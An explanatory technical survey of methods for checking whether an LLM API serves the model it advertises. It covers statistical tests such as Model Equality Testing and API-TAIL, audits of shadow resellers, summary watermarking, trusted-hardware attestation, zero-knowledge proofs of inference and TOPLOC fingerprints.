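A host that advertises one model but serves another from the first day would pass any check that only compares the API's current behavior with its past behavior. To catch the substitution, a tester needs the named model as a reference. If the model is open-weight, the tester can run the published weights, send the same prompts to that copy and to the API, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

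A language model that samples its words gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Call this distribution P for the named model and R for a cheaper substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats a dishonest endpoint as a mixture, much like the earlier formula for expected scores. With a share q of the requests going to the substitute, the endpoint's distribution is

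(1 − q) × P + q × R

An endpoint with no substitution has q = 0, one with full substitution has q = 1, and one with partial substitution has a value in between. An auditor may want to know whether q is above zero, how large it is, and which model R is.

### Why repeating a benchmark is a weak test

If an API sends 10% of requests to a model that scores 10 points lower, the benchmark score falls by only 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 69% at the usual 5% significance threshold, a tester would need about 33,000 independent answers from the API and the same number from the model's weights. On a 500-question benchmark, that is more than 60 full runs on each side.

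A score also discards most of the information in an answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that people who monitor APIs usually ask short questions and use greedy decoding, which only checks whether the most likely answers match. Many customers sample longer texts, where changes in the less likely words also matter.

Cai and colleagues also tried some quicker methods. The simplest is to ask the model its name, but the answer is unreliable. A genuine model may give the wrong name, for instance because its training data included text from other models, and a substitute will give the right one if the provider puts it in the system prompt. A quantized copy would normally give the same name as the original because it has had the same training. They also trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version, but the classifiers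 were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare whole answers. For each of 20 to 25 prompts, they collect about ten completions from the API and ten from the weights, then measure whether completions from different sources are less alike than completions from the same source. Let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which completions a and b to the same prompt have the same token. With x and x′ standing for completions from the weights, and y and y′ for completions from the API, the distance is

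D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. Here is an invented example with two completions from each source and whole words as tokens:

| Source | First completion | Second completion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a large port city | a large old city |
| API | a small port town | a small old town |

The two completions from the weights match in three positions, and so do the two from the API. The four pairs with one completion from each source match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. So D = 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If both sources were the same model, completions from different sources would match as often, on average, as completions from the same source, and D would be close to zero.

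A permutation test, like the one in log probability tracking, then shows whether D is larger than chance would produce. The test needs far more text than this example has, because four completions can be split into two pairs in only three ways. Even though the real split has the largest D, the p-value can't be lower than one in three.

With 250 completions of up to 50 tokens from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia. Swapping in a completely different model was the easiest change to detect, with a power of 100% for every pair except those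 within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. To be fair to the hosts, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights. They flagged 11:

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
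| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no host, including Together AI, learned of the results before publication.

A flagged endpoint may still serve the model it names. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. In the prompt that Gao and colleagues print, about a book of interviews, all three continuations from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year, while those from the published weights varied. Gao and colleagues conclude that Perplexity's answers were less random. A host could produce the same pattern by running the right weights at a lower temperature than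 the customer requested.

The effect on a leaderboard score is also uncertain. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, larger distances went with larger gaps in accuracy, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation in those gaps, and some endpoints with a large distance had almost no gap.

### Partial substitution and honest settings

Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing loses power when a provider substitutes only some of the answers. This happens because D is a squared distance between averages. Substituting a fraction q of the answers moves the average only that fraction of the way towards the substitute's, so the squared distance shrinks to q² × D. If a provider replaces 10% of the answers, the signal is one hundredth as large as it would be for full substitution.

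A second difficulty is that honest hosts run the same weights in different ways. They choose their own default temperature, cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt, often without documenting it. A test that compares every host with one reference setup will flag some honest hosts. A tester can raise the threshold until they all pass, but may then miss hosts that serve a different model.

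*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) uses a difference between changed settings and partial substitution. Changing a setting such as temperature makes all the answers slightly more or less typical of the named model, while partial substitution leaves most answers alone and adds a few that are very untypical. The test has three steps.

**Score the surprise in each answer.** The tester runs the named model on the text that the API returned. The surprisal of a token is minus its log probability under the named model, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The score for the whole answer is

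z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation

where the expected total and the standard deviation are those of text that the named model generates itself. Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 52, and the named model's own text would average 30 with a standard deviation of 6. Then z = 22/6, or about 3.7, which would be very unusual for an answer from that model.

The scores depend on the temperature the tester assumes. If a host runs the model a little hotter than that, every answer looks slightly surprising. The program corrects for this by fitting one temperature to the whole batch. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. A few strange answers hardly change the fit. In one test, replacing 10% of the answers moved the fitted temperature only from about 0.50 to 0.57.

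The program counts the answers whose z is still above 3 as outliers. To set the limit, the tester runs the named model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the tester finds the outlier count that 95% of honest audits stay within, then uses the largest of these counts as the limit. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 outliers in 200 answers, so an eighth would trigger an alarm.

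Mei and colleagues could not inspect the hosts' machines, so they considered an endpoint honest if the host's documentation and a short test of its settings showed nothing unusual. They tested 26 such endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9% of audits.

To measure power, they mixed real API answers from other models into answers they had generated with the named model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model:

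| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The zero is for long answers with the platform's default sampling settings, and sending more requests did not help. Even with 25% substitution and 400 requests, the power was only 0.07. The same older model was much easier to detect on another host, so how the platform ran it must have mattered as well as the similarity between the two releases. This gap is a problem because a host could easily leave an older release of the same size running by mistake.

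On short answers, Model Equality Testing and the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* both had zero power against 10% substitution once Mei and colleagues had calibrated them to accept the same honest configurations. The second method ranks each API answer among 100 answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the model. If the API serves that model, every rank should be equally common. The main comparison gave Model Equality Testing only two API answers per prompt instead of the usual ten, but the test also had zero power in a separate check with ten, even at 25% substitution.

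API-TAIL's results depend on which configurations the tester lists as legitimate. Without the five configurations that penalise repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. One host openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Hosts that used 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers, although a leaderboard might well want to list a 4-bit version separately.

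An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a leaderboard could easily repeat it. It could contact a host only after two alarms in a row, on fresh prompts. If the two audits were independent, the worst false-alarm rate would fall from 6.9% to about 0.5%. But the leaderboard would also miss more hosts that had substituted a model, since a 69% chance of detecting a substitution would fall to 48%.

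### Hosted embedding models

Checking is easier for MTEB when someone submits scores for a hosted copy of an open-weight embedding model, because the tester can embed the same text locally and compare the two vectors. The comparison can use the same 0.9999 similarity threshold as for stored vectors.

Partial substitution is also much easier to spot, because each vector is evidence on its own. If a host sent 10% of requests to another model, 50 separate requests would have a 99.5% chance of returning at least one wrong vector. As before, each text should go in its own request, with the right prefix and normalisation.

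### A developer that tests its hosts

The developer of an open-weight model has a reason to check the companies that host it, since customers who get poor answers from a host may blame the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes such a check, called the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It explains that users often choose a host for its speed and price and overlook differences in accuracy, which also affect the model's benchmark results.

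The first version looked at tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to use an outside program. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the software sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the responses with saved ones from Moonshot's own API. It checks whether the host's model calls a tool in the same situations and whether each call has the right format.

In results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster "Turbo" service made 1,984, and Fireworks made 1,703. All the calls had a valid format. The gap between Fireworks and Moonshot's standard service was about ten times the gap between Moonshot's own two services, so ordinary variation may not explain it. An agent benchmark run through Fireworks could have produced a different score, even if Fireworks had loaded the right weights.

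People often suspect the serving software in such cases. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot's API while running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The engineer debugged the setup with Moonshot's check, and the post directs readers to updated files for two versions of the model. Someone running the original files could have failed the check without substituting anything.

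According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot later added the AIME 2025 maths competition to the check, along with a test of how the host processes images. Models write long answers to the AIME problems, which expose memory faults and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release, and it plans to publish the results on a public leaderboard.

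These checks measure whether a host's service works as well as Moonshot's, which is what most customers care about. They are weaker evidence that the host is running the same model, because a different model could also produce valid tool calls. The tool-calling prompts are public, so a dishonest host could recognise them. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades, although anyone can run the published check and dispute a result.

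### An audit of resellers

Outsiders can't run a proprietary model's weights themselves, but they can compare a reseller's API with the developer's own. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Real Money, Fake Models* for what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 through the reseller's own accounts, do not document where they send requests, and operate in countries where the developer does not offer its API. Researchers use them because official access is expensive or unavailable. Switching is easy because a program needs only a new web address and can keep the official model name.

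Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 92 projects from papers at two 2024 conferences whose public code called a language model API, and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. They then traced the addresses of these APIs through other public code and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the services came from individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

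They then tested eight models on three of the services, 24 endpoints in all. A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap sent each endpoint chosen questions and compared the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one they advertised. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from its entry in the database.

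In a trial on endpoints whose models Zhang, Jiang and colleagues knew, the tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At the 3% rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. But the trial covered only three honest endpoints and three kinds of substitution, so the tool may make more mistakes on other models or unusual setups.

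Some of the individual matches look plausible. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. This substitute would be hard to notice on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the genuine GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%, a difference of about three questions. The gap was wider on the harder AIME 2025 problems, where they scored 3.33% and 14.44%.

Other matches are harder to believe. The models that two services offered as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, yet their AIME scores were only 2 to 8 points below the official ones. Such a small model should have done far worse. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have sent different requests to different models. In four of the eleven mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so cheaper computing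 does not explain them.

Services that passed the fingerprint test could still give much less accurate answers. All three services passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% on Google's API to about 37% on theirs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to a service's price.

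Zhang, Jiang and colleagues limit what they conclude from the audit. A fingerprint match supports a claim about which model answered but does not prove it, and it is not evidence that the operator meant to deceive anyone. The results apply to the 24 endpoints during a few months of 2025, not to the other 14 services, and they do not show that the 187 papers are wrong. The researchers also do not treat the use of a shadow API as misconduct. Passing the tests does not prove that an endpoint is authentic, since a close enough imitation could pass them all.

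The simplest precaution for a leaderboard is to record the API's web address along with the model name. A reviewer who saw an unfamiliar address in the reference implementation could ask the submitter to rerun the test on the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers also report the date of access and the price tier, and keep the raw responses. They also recommend repeating a few fingerprinting questions every day or every few thousand requests, because a service may change suppliers after it passes.

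### Models that only the provider holds

The official API of a proprietary model is the hardest to check. A tester can compare a reseller's API with OpenAI's, but can compare OpenAI's API only with its own past answers, as log probability tracking and B3IT do.

A tester who compares two official channels, such as Anthropic's own API and Amazon Bedrock, will not know which is right if their answers differ. If the answers agree, both channels may have moved to the same new version. The style of the answers does not identify an exact model either. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, including five of OpenAI's, and found that models from one family were usually close together. But some generations of GPT were far apart, and the two Llama generations were hard to distinguish.

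If the provider cooperates, an outside auditor can put a mark in the model's output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose this in a paper from October 2026. Their system, SumMark, marks the reasoning summary, the short account of a model's thinking that companies such as OpenAI and Google show in place of the full text. This avoids altering the answer itself. It works as follows:

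1. Before the service opens, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a list of tokens for each model, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The lists for different models overlap only partly.
2. The auditor trains a small set of extra weights for each model that makes its summaries use the listed tokens more often.
3. The provider switches on these weights whenever the model writes a summary, but cannot see the key or the list.
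4. Later, the auditor takes a published summary, counts the tokens on the named model's list and compares the count with the model's usual one.

Suppose the named model's 200-token summaries contain 110 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with only 70 is five standard deviations below average, so a different model probably wrote it. The auditor can also check the summary against the other models' lists to see which fits best.

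With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, SumMark caught at least 99.9% of substitutions on average in maths and programming tasks, and 97.5% in general ones. In the worst combination of models it caught 87.4%. The four models in the main experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so we don't yet know whether the method works as well on the much larger models that companies sell.

Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference to detection. Rewriting the summaries in a bilingual style lowered the average detection rate to 79%, because it replaced many of the listed tokens. Forgery was a more serious problem, because a provider that trained a substitute to imitate marked summaries could pass the check up to 62.9% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

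Even a genuine mark identifies only the model that wrote the summary, while a leaderboard scores the answer. A provider that generates the two separately could use the named model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that verifying the answer would require a technical link between it and the summary, or proof from the provider's own machines.

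## How could a provider prove which model it served?

A provider could use the machines that run its models to produce stronger evidence than SumMark's marks, but few do. *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs for language models, notes that only contracts currently deter providers from swapping models.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where a program can run without even the machine's owner being able to read or alter it. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing an attestation. A customer who checks the attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but no longer has to rely on the provider's claim about what is running.

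Cai and colleagues explain how to build a language model API this way. The serving program runs on the main processor and most of the model's calculations run on a GPU, so both chips need protection. NVIDIA has offered this on its GPUs since the Hopper generation. Each stage then vouches for the next:

1. When the machine starts, the processor measures the core of the operating system and its startup files.
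2. A small program in the startup files checks the disk, which holds the serving software.
3. The serving software hashes the model's weights and checks that a given model name always goes with the same hash.
4. The software also creates an encryption key, which lets customers confirm that they are connected to the protected program.

The provider has to publish the source code of its serving software so that outsiders can work out what the measurement should be, but it can keep the weights secret. Outsiders can compute the expected hash for an open-weight model, but for a proprietary model they can see only whether the hash stays the same.

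Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-3-8B on a single H100 GPU:

| | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% |

A commercial provider handles many requests at once and charges by the token, so the 2.88% overhead matters most to it. Larger models run across many GPUs, and their overhead could differ.

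NVIDIA's guarantee for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze. Because the provider has physical access to the machine, it might be able to forge an attestation by tampering with the chips, though that is much harder than changing a line in a routing table.

A few companies already sell attested inference. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. These companies sell it mainly for privacy, but the same attestation identifies the software. Providers that use TEEs carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. A security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them, and OpenRouter then disconnected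 three providers, apparently including Phala.

### An attested leaderboard entry

Suppose a company wants to list an embedding model on MTEB and offers it only through an API. With attestation, the submission could work like this:

1. The company publishes a hash of the weights and the source code of its serving software.
2. Before the test, the evaluation code asks the endpoint for an attestation. It checks the manufacturer's signature, compares the measurement with the published code and confirms that the connection uses the protected program's key.
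3. The evaluation code runs the benchmark over that connection.
4. The leaderboard row stores the score, the weights hash, the software measurement and the attestation.
5. A year later, a user sends the endpoint a random number and asks for a new attestation that includes it, so that the company cannot send back an old one. The user compares the hashes with those in the row.

If both hashes match, the user is getting the weights and serving code that produced the score, and nobody has to rerun the benchmark to check. If the weights hash differs, another model produced the score. The random number matters less to an auditor checking what ran on a past date. Miller describes public logs that keep old attestations for such audits.

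A matching hash does not show what data the company trained the weights on, so a model trained on the test questions would still have a valid attestation. It also does not show that the evaluation code is correct; HAL's grader would have skipped half of Generalist's episodes on attested hardware too. Faulty serving software passes if it is the software the company published. An attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so a company could run an ordinary endpoint next to the attested one and serve something cheaper to customers who never check.

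*Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the benchmark itself inside protected hardware (a TEE). The auditor and the provider load the model, the audit code and the dataset into the TEE, then publish the attested result in a public registry. A leaderboard can then also show which evaluation code produced the score. The method hides the questions from the provider and the weights from the auditor, which would have suited RTEB's private tests. The paper's prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1.

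### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a cryptographic proof to show which model it served without relying on a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It later attaches a proof to an answer showing that the committed weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

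Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The checker picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and computes B × r = (17, 23), then A × (17, 23) = (63, 143). C × r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, C × r would have been (63, 145). For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps and this check takes three million. If the checker works modulo a prime near two billion and draws its random numbers from that whole range, a wrong product passes at most about once in two billion attempts. Real proof systems use a similar idea, but the checker works with commitments and never sees the matrices.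 For steps that aren't multiplications, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

The provider has to do far more work than the checker. Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026) that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to fifteen minutes per inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Two systems from late 2026, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, handle larger models. Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The table uses a zkLLM run reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Solberg's figures for Sable and FlashProve.

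| System | Model | Time on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B (16.15B used per token) | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The hardware and text lengths differ, so the table doesn't reliably show which system is fastest. According to Solberg, Sable's proving time per parameter and token is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM's, but a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*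 (Constantin, 2026).

Proving every customer's request would be impractical, but a benchmark run has far fewer requests. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request of 4,096 tokens, proving 500 answers would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. The proofs would fill about 70 gigabytes. By default, FlashProve proves only one token per window, the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, and proving 500 such answers would take about 77 minutes if the prompts fit in the window.

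A leaderboard would have to list the exact version of the model that the provider's proof covers. To avoid rounding differences, Sable defines a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text collection, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two common benchmarks, but a gap of that size could change the order of a tight ranking.

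The proofs also leave out parts of a commercial service. Unlike Sable, FlashProve does not check random sampling. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier proof systems cover only a single run of the model. When an agent uses a search tool on the provider's servers, the provider could invent the search results and still prove that it ran the model correctly.

Providers can save work by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and scales to a 70-billion-parameter model, though that result comes from a single run. A checker who samples 8 of 80 layers will always catch a provider that changed every layer, but has only a 10% chance of catching a change to one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the provider commit to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and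 then reveal a small part of the calculation. This method rests on weaker assumptions than full cryptography, and the revealed part includes some of the weights.

### Fingerprints of intermediate values

A checker who already has the weights can use a method that needs much less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a fingerprint, once every 32 tokens, of the numbers in the model's last hidden layer, just before the model chooses a token. The fingerprint keeps only the 128 largest numbers, because rounding errors mostly affect small ones.

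To save space, TOPLOC stores a polynomial that passes through these values instead of listing their positions. With two values, say 9 at position 2 and 3 at position 5, the polynomial is the line 13 − 2x, and the provider sends just 13 and −2. The checker runs the same text through the weights, finds the largest values at positions 2 and 5, and gets 9 and 3 from the line. Another model would probably have its largest values elsewhere, and the line would give the wrong numbers there. The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, so 500 answers of 4,096 tokens would need about 16.5 megabytes.

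To allow for rounding, the comparison accepts up to 38 of the 128 values having a different exponent (the part of a stored number that sets its rough size), provided the remaining digits are close. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such mismatches. A hidden system prompt telling the model to praise tacos caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no errors in these tests.

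Checking is fast because the checker can process all the tokens at once, while the provider had to generate them one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to train a model on text generated by untrusted computers, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation. The project can also check batches at random. The computers' operators don't know which batches will be checked, and they lose rewards if one fails.

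A provider could pass TOPLOC's check on a leaderboard submission by having a small model write the answer, running that text through the large model and submitting the large model's fingerprint. Ong and colleagues also found that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model are hard to tell apart, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be even harder to detect. Only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights could run the check on a proprietary model.

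### Inspectors, archives and contracts

A provider can give outside evaluators access to its machines. The evaluators could hash the weights on the serving computers, read the routing rules and use TOPLOC without the provider having to release the weights. Reading the routing rules is especially useful because an attestation for one request doesn't show where the next request will be sent. But these checks cover only the period of the visit, and readers have to trust the evaluators, who may have signed an agreement that limits what they can publish.

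For retired models, the provider can archive the weights and serving software of each version that earned a published score, and rerun tests on request. Storing a model costs much less than keeping servers ready for it. But unless the provider published a hash of the files when the score first appeared, outsiders couldn't confirm that it had loaded the right ones.

Contracts require the least technical work from the provider. Chauvin and colleagues observe that providers typically offer endpoints pinned to a version, but that users have no practical way to verify that the version stays the same. A contract could penalize the provider for breaking its promise of a fixed version and require notice before any change. Someone would still have to detect a breach, and outside tests often miss small or partial substitutions. A large customer might negotiate a right to inspect the provider's records,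 but a volunteer-run leaderboard probably couldn't.

### What providers might object to

The extra computing is a serious objection to proving every answer, but a weak objection to attestation if the 3% overhead holds for larger models. Proving only a random sample of answers would reduce the computing needed. If a customer could demand a proof for one request in 1,000, chosen after the answer arrived, the proofs would add 4% to 5% to the provider's computing at Sable's overhead. A provider that used a different model for 1% of its answers would have about a 95% chance of being caught within 300 such proofs.

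Secrecy is a harder problem. Sable's proofs leak information, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. Attestation keeps the weights secret but requires the provider to publish its serving software, which may contain years of engineering that competitors would like to copy. Publishing the code of a safety filter could also help people get around it. A provider could publish only hashes of the software's private parts and let an auditor inspect the code itself, but this adds another party to trust.

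Providers also need to patch their systems, sometimes within hours of discovering a security hole or a new way to misuse a model. Attestation allows this, but every patch changes the software measurement. If a leaderboard treated any mismatch as a new model, each patch would invalidate the model's score. Storing separate hashes for the weights and the software avoids most of this problem. After a software patch, the leaderboard could keep the score, note the date of the change and rerun a few tasks. It would need a full rerun only if those results or the weights hash had changed.
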